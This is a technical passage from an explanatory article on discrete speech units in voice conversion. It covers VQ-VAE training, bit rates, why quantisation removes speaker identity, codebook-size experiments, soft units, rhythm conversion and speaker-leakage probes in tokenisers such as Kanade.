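Here e is the chosen entry, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats whatever is in the brackets as fixed.

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the input. Training requires working out how a small change in each part of the network would alter the loss. The nearest-entry rule makes this difficult because a small change in z_e usually leaves the chosen entry the same. The researchers get round this with the straight-through estimator, which copies the decoder's correction signal back to the encoder as if the quantiser weren't there. The first term therefore trains the encoder and decoder but not the codebook.

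The codebook term therefore moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's vector. The commitment term, weighted by β, moves the encoder's vector towards the entry. Without the commitment term, the encoder's output could keep growing faster than the codebook entries could follow. For speaker A's vector and entry 2, the codebook term is 2.44 and the commitment term is 0.61, using the paper's β of 0.25. Results hardly changed for β between 0.1 and 2.0.

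Instead of using the codebook term in the loss, researchers can set each codebook entry to the average of the vectors assigned to it, as in k-means. Because training uses small batches, in practice they use a running average that keeps about 99% of its old value at each step. A VQ-VAE trained this way works like k-means, except that the vectors being clustered change during training as the encoder adjusts to the codebook and the decoder.

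Codebook collapse is a common fault in which training settles on a few entries and never uses the rest. *Say More with Less*, a 2025 study of a tokeniser with a variable frame rate, found that all entries were in use in a codebook of 2,048, but only 40% in a codebook of 16,384.

The codes partly correspond to phonemes. In the 2017 paper, matching each of 128 codes to its most likely phoneme out of 41 gave the right phoneme for 49.3% of frames, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme.

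### Counting the bits

If a system produces F units a second from a codebook of K entries, its bit rate is at most

R = F × log₂ K

With 50 frames a second and K = 64, each unit takes 6 bits and R is 300 bits a second. Audio sampled at 16 kHz with 16 bits per sample takes 256,000 bits a second, about 850 times as much. The units with K = 100 take 332 bits a second.

The formula gives an upper limit, which a system reaches only if it uses all entries equally often and in no predictable order. The formula gives 14 bits per unit for the collapsed codebook of 16,384 entries, but with 40% of them in use, the codebook can carry at most 12.7.

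Frame rate and codebook size can partly substitute for each other. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a text-to-speech test in which halving the rate from 25 to 12.5 units a second, while keeping 6,561 codes, made the words and the voice less accurate. Enlarging the codebook to 59,049 codes recovered the loss. By the formula, this setting uses about 198 bits a second, compared with 317 for the original.

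A phonetic transcription of the same speech would need only about 39 bits a second, according to *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge* (van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper, 2020). So a code of 300 bits a second has more than seven times the capacity the phonemes need, and the rest can carry other information.

### Phonemes, posteriorgrams and codec tokens

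Three other representations look similar to discrete speech units, and papers sometimes mix them up.

A phoneme is a category in a particular language, whereas a unit is a region in a network's vector space. Phonemes vary in length, but every unit covers 20 milliseconds, so a long vowel may come out as 17 17 17 42 42. Several units can correspond to one phoneme, depending on the sounds around it. Some systems merge repeats, which turns the example into 17 42. This brings the sequence closer to a transcription but discards the durations.

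A phonetic posteriorgram (PPG) gives a speech recogniser's probability for each phoneme in each frame. These values are continuous, and the recogniser must be trained on transcribed speech, whereas k-means units on HuBERT need no transcripts. The PPGs in the Vevo experiments have 29 classes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as phonemes. However, HuBERT's recogniser also has 29 outputs (26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank), so these PPGs probably represent spelling. This makes little difference to voice conversion, because letters don't reveal the speaker either.

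A general audio codec, such as EnCodec or Mimi, compresses sound for storage or transmission. It also has an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder, and its tokens are also codebook indices. But its decoder usually receives only the tokens, so they must encode the voice, the room and the background noise. One codebook is too small for that, so many codecs quantise the vector, subtract the chosen entry, quantise the remainder with another codebook, and repeat. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, EnCodec used eight codebooks of 1,024 entries at 75 frames a second, or 6,000 bits a second. Speech rebuilt from its tokens had gross pitch errors of 1.3% and a word error rate of 1.5%. Speech rebuilt from HuBERT units, at 550 bits a second, had gross pitch errors of 15.7% and a word error rate of 1.9%. The HuBERT units therefore kept nearly all the words at less than a tenth of the bit rate, but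 lost much of the intonation.

Tokens from a codec's coarsest codebook still vary with the speaker. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) compared Mimi's first-codebook tokens for 58 people reading the same two sentences. At a given position in the sentence, the entropy of the token across speakers was 3.8 bits for one sentence and 4.3 for the other, equivalent to about 14 and 20 equally common tokens. The entropy would be zero if the token depended only on the words and everyone spoke in step. The paper compares these values with the 11-bit maximum for 2,048 codes, but 58 speakers can't produce more than 5.9 bits, so the variation is larger than that comparison suggests. Part of it comes from timing, since people don't reach each sound at the same moment.

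Units from self-supervised models are also easier for a speech recogniser to use than codec tokens. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) hypothesises that this is because their vectors record the neighbouring sounds as well as the current one.

### The bottleneck argument

The usual explanation of why units drop the speaker treats the quantiser as a bottleneck:

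1. The code has few bits.
2. The speaker's voice stays the same throughout an utterance, while the speech sounds change many times a second.
3. The decoder receives the speaker's identity separately.
4. Training rewards the system only for rebuilding the speech accurately.

The decoder already has information about the voice, so training should push the code to use its bits for what changes instead. The code should then contain the speech sounds and little of the speaker.

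The low bit rate can't fully explain why discrete units drop the speaker. Three seconds of speech at 300 bits per second is 900 bits, and identifying one of 251 speakers takes only 8. If the encoder could store the speaker's identity just once per utterance, that would use less than 1% of the available bits.

An encoder can't easily spread a description of the voice across a sentence, because the quantiser deals with each frame separately. To mark even one distinction in every frame, such as a deep or a high voice, the codebook needs two entries for each sound. That takes one bit in six and leaves 32 distinguishable sounds instead of 64. Describing the voice once per sentence would take few bits by comparison, so the argument works best if something stops the encoder from spreading information over several frames. Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019) used time-jitter regularisation for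 this in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*. During training, the system randomly replaces a code with the one next to it, so any scheme that relies on the exact order of neighbouring codes breaks down.

A person's voice is only roughly constant, because timbre varies. A speaker embedding captures the average timbre but not changes over time, such as a creak at the end of a phrase or a burst of laughter, so training can still push the encoder to keep them.

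### Units made without a decoder

The more serious objection is that the argument doesn't describe the most common units, which are made by k-means clustering of HuBERT's vectors, without a decoder. HuBERT isn't given the speaker's identity or trained to rebuild sound. The clustering uses only the vectors, and the vocoder comes later, after the units are fixed. If these units are largely independent of the speaker, the cause must be the arrangement of HuBERT's vectors and the coarseness of the clustering.

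A little algebra shows how that could work. A vector x gets unit i rather than unit j if it is closer to e_i, and

‖x − e_i‖² − ‖x − e_j‖² = −2x·(e_i − e_j) + ‖e_i‖² − ‖e_j‖²

Suppose another person says the same sound and the voice shifts the vector by v. The difference between its squared distances to entries i and j changes by −2v·(e_i − e_j). If the shift is at right angles to the line between the two entries, the dot product is zero and the choice between them stays the same, however large the shift. In the example above, the shift from speaker A to speaker B is (0.6, 0.2), and entries 2 and 4 differ by (1, −3). The dot product is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so unit 2 is closer than unit 4 by 1.60 in squared distance for both speakers. The shift from A to C is (0.1, 0.7), which gives a dot product of −2.0, and unit 4 is chosen over unit 2.

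The units will not depend on the voice if the encoder represents voices and speech sounds in different directions and the codebook entries differ mainly in the directions of speech sounds. There is some evidence for the first condition. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) used principal component analysis to find the directions in which speakers differ most and the directions in which speech sounds differ most, and found that the two sets were nearly at right angles in two models. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024), which covers more models, adds that training rearranges the phonetic information much more than the speaker information.

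A small codebook also helps remove the speaker. K-means reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their nearest codebook entries, so when it has few entries, it spreads them along the directions in which the vectors differ most. In a network trained to predict speech sounds, those directions are probably phonetic. With more entries, k-means starts to divide each sound into variants, and eventually some of these differ by voice. If this explanation is right, large codebooks should retain more speaker information than small ones, even without a decoder.

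The bottleneck argument predicts the same thing, so a test of codebook size can support both accounts without deciding between them.

### What happens as the codebook shrinks

For Vevo, Zhang and colleagues varied K from 16,384 down to 8. They took vectors from the 18th layer of a large HuBERT model and quantised them with a VQ-VAE. Its decoder rebuilds HuBERT's vectors rather than sound, and it receives only the code, with no information about the speaker. In this respect the tokeniser is closer to k-means than to the system in the bottleneck argument. A separate network later adds the target voice by turning the codes and a reference recording into a spectrogram. The researchers trained this network separately for each kind of code, on 6,000 hours of speech.

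The evaluation measured how similar the output was to the source and target speakers, its word error rate (WER) and, for emotional speech only, how well its F0 correlated with the source's. Genuine speech had a WER of 5.5%.

| Representation | Maximum bits per second | Similarity to source | Similarity to target | WER | F0 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous HuBERT vectors | – | 0.505 | 0.250 | 5.3% | 0.824 |
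| VQ-VAE, K = 16,384 | 700 | 0.306 | 0.398 | 6.8% | 0.826 |
| VQ-VAE, K = 4,096 | 600 | 0.236 | 0.403 | 6.9% | 0.797 |
| VQ-VAE, K = 1,024 | 500 | 0.249 | 0.418 | 7.0% | 0.764 |
| VQ-VAE, K = 32 | 250 | 0.161 | 0.426 | 9.7% | 0.706 |
| VQ-VAE, K = 16 | 200 | 0.146 | 0.441 | 13.2% | 0.672 |
| VQ-VAE, K = 8 | 150 | 0.109 | 0.392 | 21.8% | 0.675 |
| K-means, K = 1,024 | 500 | 0.150 | 0.398 | 11.5% | 0.734 |
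| PPGs | – | 0.157 | 0.449 | 6.1% | 0.741 |

The source speaker's voice, the melody and the words are lost at different points as the number of entries, K, falls. Quantising to 16,384 entries removes a good part of the voice and raises the WER by 1.5 points, but leaves the melody intact. Reducing K to 4,096 lowers the similarity to the source speaker again, from 0.306 to 0.236, with almost no effect on the words. Between 4,096 and 32, the melody degrades and the WER rises by nearly three points. Below 32, the words degrade badly. At K = 8, the output is about as unlike the source speaker as genuine speech from another person (0.087), but a recogniser gets more than one word in five wrong.

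Both accounts imply this order, with one exception. At K = 1,024 the similarity to the source is 0.249, slightly higher than at 4,096. Chance is a reasonable explanation, since the difference is small, the scores have no margins of error, and each row comes from a separate training run. Differences between neighbouring rows are therefore poor evidence of a trend, but the fall from 0.306 to 0.109 over the whole range is much harder to attribute to chance.

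Similarity to the target speaker rises much less than similarity to the source falls. Target similarity increases from 0.398 to 0.441, then drops at K = 8, and stays well below the 0.762 of genuine speech. Removing the source speaker from the code allows for the target voice, but the later network still has to produce it.

The researchers also examined what the extra entries in a large codebook encode. They used the ABX test, which takes two recordings of one syllable, say "bit", and one of a similar syllable, such as "bet", and counts how often a "bit" lies closer to the "bet" than to the other "bit". For VQ-VAE codes, the error rate within a single speaker fell from 16.4% at K = 8 to 10.0% at K = 1,024, and was still 10.0% at K = 16,384. F0 correlation kept rising between K = 1,024 and K = 16,384, from 0.764 to 0.826. Beyond about a thousand entries, then, the additional codes do little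 to distinguish speech sounds and seem to encode melody and, judging by the similarity to the source, voice.

The k-means row is the most awkward one for a simple version of the bottleneck argument. It has the same K and the same 500 bits a second as a VQ-VAE row, yet its similarity to the source is 0.150 instead of 0.249, and its WER is 11.5% instead of 7.0%. The number of bits limits how much a code can hold without settling what it holds. Guo and colleagues provide more examples. They converted 500 utterances with several kinds of tokens, training the same type of vocoder for each of the tokens that come without a decoder:

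| Tokens | Maximum bits per second | WER | Similarity to target | F0 correlation with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSCodec | 450 | 4.0% | 0.852 | 0.697 |
| HuBERT, k-means | 550 | 2.0% | 0.876 | 0.375 |
| wav2vec 2.0, k-means | 550 | 2.8% | 0.880 | 0.492 |
| wav2vec 2.0, its own quantiser | 900 | 4.4% | 0.814 | 0.759 |
| TiCodec | 1,500 | 2.6% | 0.642 | 0.886 |

These similarity scores come from a different verifier than Vevo's, so the two sets can't be compared. LSCodec, which is designed to remove speaker identity, has the lowest bit rate in the table and keeps nearly twice as much of the melody as HuBERT units do, as measured by F0 correlation. Its training distorts the input's timbre and gives the decoder the true timbre from elsewhere, so storing melody in the code is useful but storing timbre is not. The two wav2vec 2.0 rows come from the same model. Its built-in quantiser works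 on early vectors, which are close to the sound, and keeps more of both the melody and the speaker than k-means on a deep layer does. Guo and colleagues point out that TiCodec's high F0 correlation is partly an artefact, since an output that still sounds much like the source speaker will naturally match the source's pitch.

*ProsoCodec* (2026) extends the idea that a code drops whatever the decoder gets elsewhere. Its decoder receives the text as well as the speaker, so the code is needed mainly for the prosody, and 12.5 units a second from a codebook of 4,096 entries, or 150 bits a second, are enough. With more bits, the system resynthesized a speaker's own voice better, but the source speaker's timbre leaked into conversions. When the researchers removed the code, the system still spoke the right words in the right voice, but the melody no longer followed the source.

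### Earlier experiments with a speaker input

Vevo's tokeniser never receives the speaker's identity, so its results can't show whether giving that information to the decoder makes a difference. Chorowski and colleagues tested this earlier with autoencoders whose decoder was a WaveNet, a network that generates a waveform one measurement at a time from the preceding ones. The decoder also received a speaker label. Removing the label lowered the accuracy with which the codes identified phonemes by three percentage points. That fits the argument, since without the label the codes had to take on some of the speaker's voice, but the effect is modest.

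A side experiment varied how much of the preceding sound the WaveNet decoder could use. When it could use less than about 10 milliseconds, a classifier could tell the speaker's gender from the codes nearly 80% of the time. When it could use more, this fell to about 60%, and phoneme accuracy rose from 55% to nearly 65%. A decoder with enough context can infer the voice from the sound it has just produced, so the codes need to carry less information about it.

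They also compared three kinds of bottleneck. One squeezed the vector into fewer numbers, another added random noise to it (a variational autoencoder, or VAE), and the VQ-VAE quantised it. They used classifiers to identify the speaker and the phoneme at several points in each model. The squeezed vectors remained highly informative about both, while the noisy ones lost some information about each. In the VQ-VAE, speaker information disappeared mainly at the quantisation step, where speaker identification fell close to 0% and gender classification was close to chance. Phoneme accuracy stayed comparable to that of the squeezed vectors at higher bit rates. The researchers left open whether this was due to quantisation or to the absence of random noise.

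Their default setting was 14 bits at 50 codes a second, or 700 bits a second, the same rate as Vevo's largest codebook, which leaked noticeable speaker information. Their codes appeared to leak less, perhaps partly because they gave the encoder MFCCs, which had already lost the pitch, and applied time jitter during training. The difference may also come partly from the measurements. They trained classifiers on the codes, while Vevo's researchers measured the converted speech, and *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) warns that speaker information found by a classifier is not the same as the timbre similarity people hear.

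Van Niekerk and colleagues (2020) found that quantisation removes much less speaker information. Their VQ-VAE had 512 codes, a decoder with a speaker input, and training speech from more than 100 people. A classifier identified the speaker from the encoder's vectors in 98.8% of cases and from the quantised codes in 65.8%, so the codes were still far from anonymous. The study used spectrograms as input instead of MFCCs, which could explain part of the gap between the two sets of results.

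The same study contains the best evidence on the objection about decoders. Its other model, VQ-CPC, puts a quantiser inside contrastive predictive coding, and it learns its codes with no decoder and no speaker label. The researchers added a vocoder only afterwards. What they varied was the source of the decoys:

| Model | Speaker identified before quantisation | Speaker identified from the codes | ABX error |
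|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE | 98.8% | 65.8% | 14.0% |
| VQ-CPC, decoys from other speakers too | 98.5% | 80.3% | 36.2% |
| VQ-CPC, decoys from the same speaker | 94.9% | 47.4% | 13.4% |
| CPC without a quantiser, decoys from the same speaker | 99.7% (no quantisation) | – | 16.4% |

When the model has to pick the right answer from among decoys spoken by the same person, the voice doesn't help, and the codes hold less information about the speaker than those of the VQ-VAE. When the decoys come from other people, the voice helps a lot, so it takes up room in the codebook, which then represents the speech sounds much less well. Same-speaker decoys therefore make the voice useless during training, as does giving the decoder a speaker label. But that isn't enough by itself. CPC without a quantiser was also trained with same-speaker decoys, yet it kept nearly everything about the speaker, and the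 researchers couldn't get it to convert voices at all. Its continuous vectors had enough capacity to keep the voice as well as the speech sounds.

Another entry in the challenge, by Chen and Hain, used 65,536 possible codes at half the frame rate of VQ-CPC, which gave it a slightly lower bit rate. On the English recordings, listeners transcribed 18% of the characters wrongly for Chen and Hain's system and 38% for VQ-CPC. They rated similarity to the target speaker at 2.57 out of 5 and 3.80 respectively. Van Niekerk and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between intelligible speech and a convincing change of voice, caused by the large codebook. If they are right, the number of codes available per frame matters more than the bit rate, which would fit with the extra codes needed to mark the voice in every frame. The Indonesian results weaken the case. The larger codebook again gave clearer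 words (15% of characters wrong against 27%), but the similarity ratings were practically equal, at 2.67 and 2.68.

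## What the units lose and what they still reveal about the speaker

The codebook sweep for Vevo showed that coarser units cause more mispronunciations and lose more of the melody, while finer units keep more traces of the source speaker. Researchers have tried to restore what the units lose and to keep the remaining traces of the speaker out of the output, but improving one often makes the other worse.

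### How "fin" becomes "thin"

The consonants "f" and "th" are both faint hisses made near the front of the mouth. A frame from the middle of an "f" can give a vector close to the boundary between a unit that usually stands for "f" and one that usually stands for "th". If the vector is slightly nearer to the "th" unit, the quantiser outputs that unit. The decoder gets no sign that the choice was close, and the converted voice says "thin" instead of "fin".

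van Niekerk and colleagues use this example to introduce soft speech units, which keep the uncertainty. A soft unit is a vector s, and the probability it gives to discrete unit i is

p(i | s) = exp(sim(s, eᵢ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(s, eₖ) / τ)

where eᵢ is a vector that the network learns for unit i, sim is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all K units. The temperature τ controls how strongly the formula favours the closest unit. Suppose s has a similarity of 0.82 to the "th" unit, 0.80 to the "f" unit and much less to all the others. With τ = 0.1, "th" gets about 55% and "f" about 45%. A discrete unit would record only "th". The next network receives the whole vector s, so it can use the neighbouring sounds to settle on "f" after all.

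To train the soft encoder, the researchers clustered HuBERT's vectors into 100 units, then trained HuBERT further on 960 hours of audiobooks to predict each frame's unit. Since the units contain little information about the speaker, representing the voice doesn't help the network predict them. However, the loss depends only on the predicted probabilities and doesn't penalise other information in s, so some of the voice can survive.

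They compared three inputs to otherwise similar converters, all of which produced speech in the LJSpeech voice. A speaker EER of 50% again means a perfect copy of that voice.

| Input | Word error rate | Phoneme error rate | Speaker EER | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete HuBERT units | 5.4% | 10.4% | 49.8% | 3.69 |
| Soft HuBERT units | 2.6% | 7.8% | 45.6% | 4.15 |
| Raw HuBERT vectors | 2.8% | 11.3% | 27.8% | – |
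| Genuine source recordings | 2.0% | 7.9% | – | 4.57 |

Soft units halved the word errors compared with discrete units but lowered the EER by about four points. Raw vectors did no better on words and had a much lower EER, so soft units kept nearly all the useful information with a much smaller drop in EER. CPC showed the same pattern with a larger gap, with an EER of 5.2% for raw vectors, 41.3% for soft units and 50.0% for discrete units. The naturalness gain is well outside the margins of error of about 0.13. The researchers attribute some of it to clearer words and some to better prosody.

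Most of the phoneme improvement came from consonants, especially "ch", "j", "k" and "g". This fits the explanation because many consonants last only a few frames, so one wrong unit does more damage than it would in a long vowel.

### Sounds the codebook has no entry for

The same systems, trained only on English, then converted French and Afrikaans speech. On French, the word error rate was 64.6% with discrete units and 28.2% with soft units, against 14.6% for the genuine recordings. Switching from discrete to soft units also lowered the speaker EER from 49.6% to 33.9%. On Afrikaans, the same switch lowered the word error rate from 24.7% to 12.9% and the EER from 37.6% to 28.2%.

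An English codebook probably has no entry for the vowel in French "tu", so the quantiser picks the nearest English sound. A soft unit can place the vowel between several English ones. That extra detail also captures a foreign accent, which the researchers suspect lowered the EER. It isn't obvious that this should count as leakage, because a converter that speaks French has to produce French sounds, and the verifier compared them with a woman reading English. The discrete system probably matched her so well partly because it turned French into English sounds, getting almost two in three words wrong.

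### Softening units that already exist

The soft encoder needs further training of HuBERT, and its output is continuous, so researchers can't store training data as compact unit numbers. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference*, avoid both problems by training the vocoder on ordinary discrete units and softening them only at conversion time. If D_k is the squared distance from a frame's vector to codebook entry k, the frame's probability for unit k is

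p(k) = exp(−D_k / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Dⱼ / τ)

The vocoder then receives the average of the embeddings it has learned for all the units, weighted by these probabilities.

In the earlier example with three speakers and a codebook of four entries, the quantiser gave speakers A and B unit 2 and speaker C unit 4, although A and C said the same vowel. Softening with τ = 2 makes A's vector 63% unit 2 and 28% unit 4, and C's 20% unit 2 and 68% unit 4, so the two now overlap. B's vector becomes 68% unit 2 and 30% unit 4, which brings back a little of the difference between A and B that the quantiser had erased.

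In the experiments, the vocoder learned from the LJSpeech recordings, and the system converted speech by other people into that voice. The units came from WavLM, a self-supervised model similar to HuBERT:

| Codebook size | Word error rate, discrete | Word error rate, softened | Similarity to target, discrete | Similarity to target, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 21.2% | 16.2% | 0.799 | 0.807 |
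| 1,024 | 7.6% | 6.1% | 0.818 | 0.830 |
| 4,096 | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0.806 | 0.820 |
| Continuous vectors | 3.1% | – | 0.727 | – |

With softening, similarity to the target speaker rose slightly instead of falling. Softening may have let through no more of the source speaker's voice. But its output also scored higher on predicted sound quality, and cleaner sound tends to raise a verifier's similarity scores, so quality may explain the rise. Onda and colleagues report that softening also made phonemes change less often between input and output.

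Softening closes less than half of the gap to continuous vectors. It also requires choosing a temperature, τ. In the group's speech recognition tests, errors fell as τ rose, then increased again because a very high temperature makes all the units almost equally likely. Japanese-accented English needed a higher τ than other speech. Softening also requires the original vectors at conversion time, so it can't help when only the unit numbers remain.

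### The melody

Softening the units does little to preserve intonation. With 128 units, it raised the correlation between source and output F0 from 0.430 to 0.447, and even continuous vectors reached only 0.501.

Huang and colleagues, who developed Kanade, tested how much of this loss comes from k-means clustering. They built a reference system with the same WavLM layers and a speaker embedding like Kanade's, but with k-means units in place of Kanade's codes. Both systems produced 25 codes a second, at 341 bits a second. When the systems rebuilt recordings in the speakers' own voices, the F0 correlation was 0.67 with k-means units, 0.88 with Kanade, and 0.94 with a version that used continuous features. A small network trained to predict F0 from the codes alone produced predictions that correlated with the real F0 at 0.53 for k-means and 0.75 for Kanade.

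They suspect that distances between vectors in these layers reflect speech sounds much more than pitch. If so, two frames of the same vowel at different pitches would lie close together, and k-means, which uses only distances, would put them in the same cluster.

In English, this loss makes speech sound flat or changes its emphasis, but in tone languages such as Mandarin and Yorùbá, which distinguish words by pitch, it can change the word. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) tests units in both languages with small classifiers that try to identify the vowel and its tone from the vector behind each code, such as the k-means centroid. It concludes that lexical tone is hard to quantize.

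Published studies disagree on how much prosody the units keep. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* attributes much of the disagreement to indirect tests, such as converting speech and measuring the result, which depends on the decoder and its training data as well as on the units. A decoder that has learned typical English intonation can produce a plausible pattern that the units never encoded. Correlating the output's F0 with the source's catches much of this, since plausible intonation may still differ from the source's. One way to preserve prosody is to encode it separately, as ProsoCodec does.

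### The source speaker's timing

Because each unit normally produces a fixed length of sound, a slow speaker converted into a fast one's voice still speaks slowly.

van Niekerk, Carbonneau and Kamper (2023), in *Rhythm Modeling for Voice Conversion*, describe Urhythmic, a system that converts the timing too, without transcripts or paired recordings. It groups soft units into three kinds of segment: silences, obstruents (sounds such as "s" and "t") and sonorants (vowels and sounds such as "m" and "l"). The simpler version counts sonorants per second to estimate speaking rate, then stretches or compresses the whole sentence by the ratio between the two speakers' rates. The count correlated with the true syllable rate at 0.95.

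The finer version adjusts each segment separately. It changes a segment of length x to

y = F_target⁻¹(F_source(x))

where F(x) is the share of a speaker's segments of that kind that last no longer than x. If a pause is longer than 80% of the source speaker's pauses, the system makes it longer than 80% of the target speaker's pauses.

The researchers tested this on the three fastest and three slowest speakers from one region of England in the VCTK corpus. Before any change to the timing, the pause lengths in the converted speech were 270 away from the target's, on a measure of distance between distributions. Adjusting the overall rate reduced this to 207, and the finer method reduced it to 70. Listeners rated similarity to the target speaker on a four-point scale:

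| Timing | Similarity (listeners) | Speaker EER | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source speaker's | 3.25 | 47.4% | 3.85 |
| Overall rate adjusted | 3.56 | 46.0% | 3.67 |
| Each segment adjusted | 3.41 | 47.3% | 3.74 |
| Genuine target speech | 3.63 | – | 4.02 |

Listeners found the voice noticeably more like the target's after the overall rate was adjusted, but the verifier's score hardly changed. This agrees with Carbonneau and colleagues' finding that verifiers mostly ignore speaking rate. The finer method copied pauses much better, but listeners didn't rate it higher. The margins of error for the two methods overlap, so their ranking may be due to chance. Naturalness fell slightly with both methods, also within the margins of error.

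Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. An actor dubbing a film wants to keep their own timing, and Urhythmic would replace it with the target speaker's.

### Looking for the speaker in the codes

To test whether codes still contain speaker information, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to identify the speaker from the codes alone. Huang and colleagues trained the same type of network on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity recordings, to probe Kanade and three other tokenisers that try to separate content from the voice. One task was to identify the speaker, and the other was to decide whether two recordings came from the same person. In the second task, random guessing gives an equal error rate (EER) of 50%.

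| System | Speaker named from content codes | Speaker named from voice representation | Verification EER from content codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACodec | 76.8% | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| TiCodec | 56.2% | 4.3% | 13.4% |
| BiCodec | 0.5% | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Kanade, 12.5 codes a second | 0.2% | 78.8% | 44.1% |
| Kanade, 25 codes a second | 0.3% | 78.6% | 36.2% |

FACodec was trained with gradient reversal to keep its codes from revealing the speaker. A classifier tries to identify the speaker during training, and the encoder changes in whichever direction makes the classifier worse. The new probe still identified the speaker from the content codes 76.8% of the time. This is probably partly because FACodec uses 480 codes a second in six layers, three of them for leftover acoustic detail, and the probe seems to have received all six. The figure may therefore overstate what the phonetic codes reveal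 on their own.

Kanade's codes still help to decide whether two recordings share a speaker, since their verification EER of 36.2% is well below the 50% expected by chance. Even the 0.3% identification accuracy is about four times the chance rate of 0.08% for the collection's 1,251 speakers.

A probe that identifies the speaker proves that the codes contain speaker information, but a probe can also fail when the information is there. FACodec's voice representation is an embedding that its developers trained to distinguish speakers, yet the probe identified the right speaker only 0.3% of the time, the same figure as for Kanade's content codes. The information must be there in some form, but the probe, which was a smaller network for this kind of input, failed to learn how to use it.

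### How Kanade separates the two

Kanade starts from WavLM, which stays fixed during training. Deeper layers of such models carry more information about speech sounds, and shallower layers carry more about the voice, so Kanade has two branches. The content branch takes layers 6 and 9, processes them with a further network, and produces 12.5 or 25 codes a second. The global branch takes layers 1 and 2 and compresses the whole recording into a single vector of 128 numbers. The decoder combines the codes and the vector into a spectrogram, and a vocoder turns that into sound. The design relies on the bottleneck argument that a single vector can't represent anything that changes during a sentence, so words and melody have to go through the codes, while the voice can go through the vector.

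Kanade's quantiser has no learned codebook. It uses finite scalar quantisation (FSQ), in which the encoder reduces each vector to a few numbers, squeezes each number into a fixed range, and rounds it to the nearest of a few levels. With five levels, for example, the range runs from −2 to 2, so 1.3 becomes 1. Kanade uses five numbers with 8, 8, 8, 5 and 5 levels, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 12,800 possible codes. Because it has no codebook entries to train, FSQ avoids codebook collapse, and Kanade uses its codes almost evenly (97% of the maximum entropy).

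Training minimises two errors at the same time. One measures how well the system rebuilds the WavLM features, which are sensitive to speech sounds. The other measures how well it rebuilds the spectrogram, which is sensitive to prosody. To see what each part contributes, Huang and colleagues removed them one by one from the version with 12.5 codes a second, before a final stage of training that sharpens the sound:

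| Version | Word error rate | Listeners' rating (to 100) | F0 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5% | 69.0 | 0.84 |
| No global branch | 6.1% | 24.0 | 0.66 |
| No feature error | 8.0% | 68.5 | 0.84 |
| Feature error first, spectrogram error later | 3.3% | 60.7 | 0.76 |
| Learned codebook instead of FSQ | 25.8% | 43.7 | 0.69 |

Without the global branch, the codes also had to describe the voice, and all the results got worse. Training on the two errors one after the other kept the words but lost some of the melody, because the codes were already fixed when training on the spectrogram error began. The learned codebook did surprisingly badly, but Vevo's learned codebook of 16,384 entries worked much better. The poor result may therefore reflect how hard such codebooks are to train more than any limit on what they can represent.

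All these tests measured how well the system rebuilt speech, not how much speaker information each version's codes contained, so they can't show which part of the design removes that information. Comparing the two code rates gives a better clue. Going from 12.5 to 25 codes a second lowered the word error rate in reconstruction from 3.3% to 2.4% and raised the F0 correlation in conversion from 0.64 to 0.71. It also lowered the probe's verification EER from 44.1% to 36.2%, so the codes revealed more about the speaker. Some of that extra information could be intonation, which varies between people, as timbre does.

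In a conversion test with 1,000 pairs of recordings, the faster version of Kanade got 0.7% of the words wrong. Listeners rated its similarity to the target speaker at 77.1 out of 100, compared with 74.5 for genuine recordings, a difference within the margins of error. The two systems whose codes revealed the most about the speaker, FACodec and TiCodec, scored lower, at 62.6 and 68.0. The researchers often heard a mix of male and female characteristics in the output of the weaker systems.

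Kanade was trained on 586 hours of English audiobooks and works less well on other speech. A recogniser got 14.9% of the words wrong in recordings of Japanese-accented English, and 22.9% after Kanade rebuilt them. Huang and colleagues suspect the "fin" problem, in which sounds between two English categories are assigned to the wrong one and the recogniser gets no sign that they were ambiguous. When a speaker's emotion changed in the middle of a recording, some of the style went into the single global vector, and the rebuilt speech sounded more uniform than the original.

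### Codes trained on transcripts

In *DSA-Tokenizer*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use transcripts to determine what the codes keep. They trained HuBERT with an FSQ quantiser to transcribe about 4,000 hours of Chinese and English speech. Transcription doesn't require information about the voice, so this training does little to make the codes represent it. A probe identified the speaker from these codes 2.35% of the time. A recogniser trained on the codes had a word error rate of 6.28%, the lowest among the tokenisers compared. A second set of codes represents the voice and delivery, which conversion takes from the target speaker's recording.

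The method needs transcribed speech, and it likely loses the source speaker's intonation along with the voice. The researchers probed for information about words and speakers but left prosody and emotion to future work.

Their experiments also show why reconstruction quality is a poor measure of leakage. In one part of the training, the decoder has to complete a recording after receiving the voice codes for only its beginning. Without this part, the word error rate barely changed when the system rebuilt a recording from its own codes (from 2.16% to 2.25%), but it rose from 2.58% to 134.85% when the words and the voice came from different recordings. In reconstruction, both sets of codes describe the same recording, so it doesn't matter which of them supplies the words.

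Li, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue in *DisCo-Speech* that content, prosody and timbre depend on one another, so strict separation destroys information and weak separation lets it leak. Their system penalises overlap between the representations without requiring it to be zero. The target average cosine similarity is 0.01 between prosody and content, but only 0.0001 between prosody and timbre, because the researchers expect melody to depend more on the words than on the voice.

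### Changing the voice in the training audio

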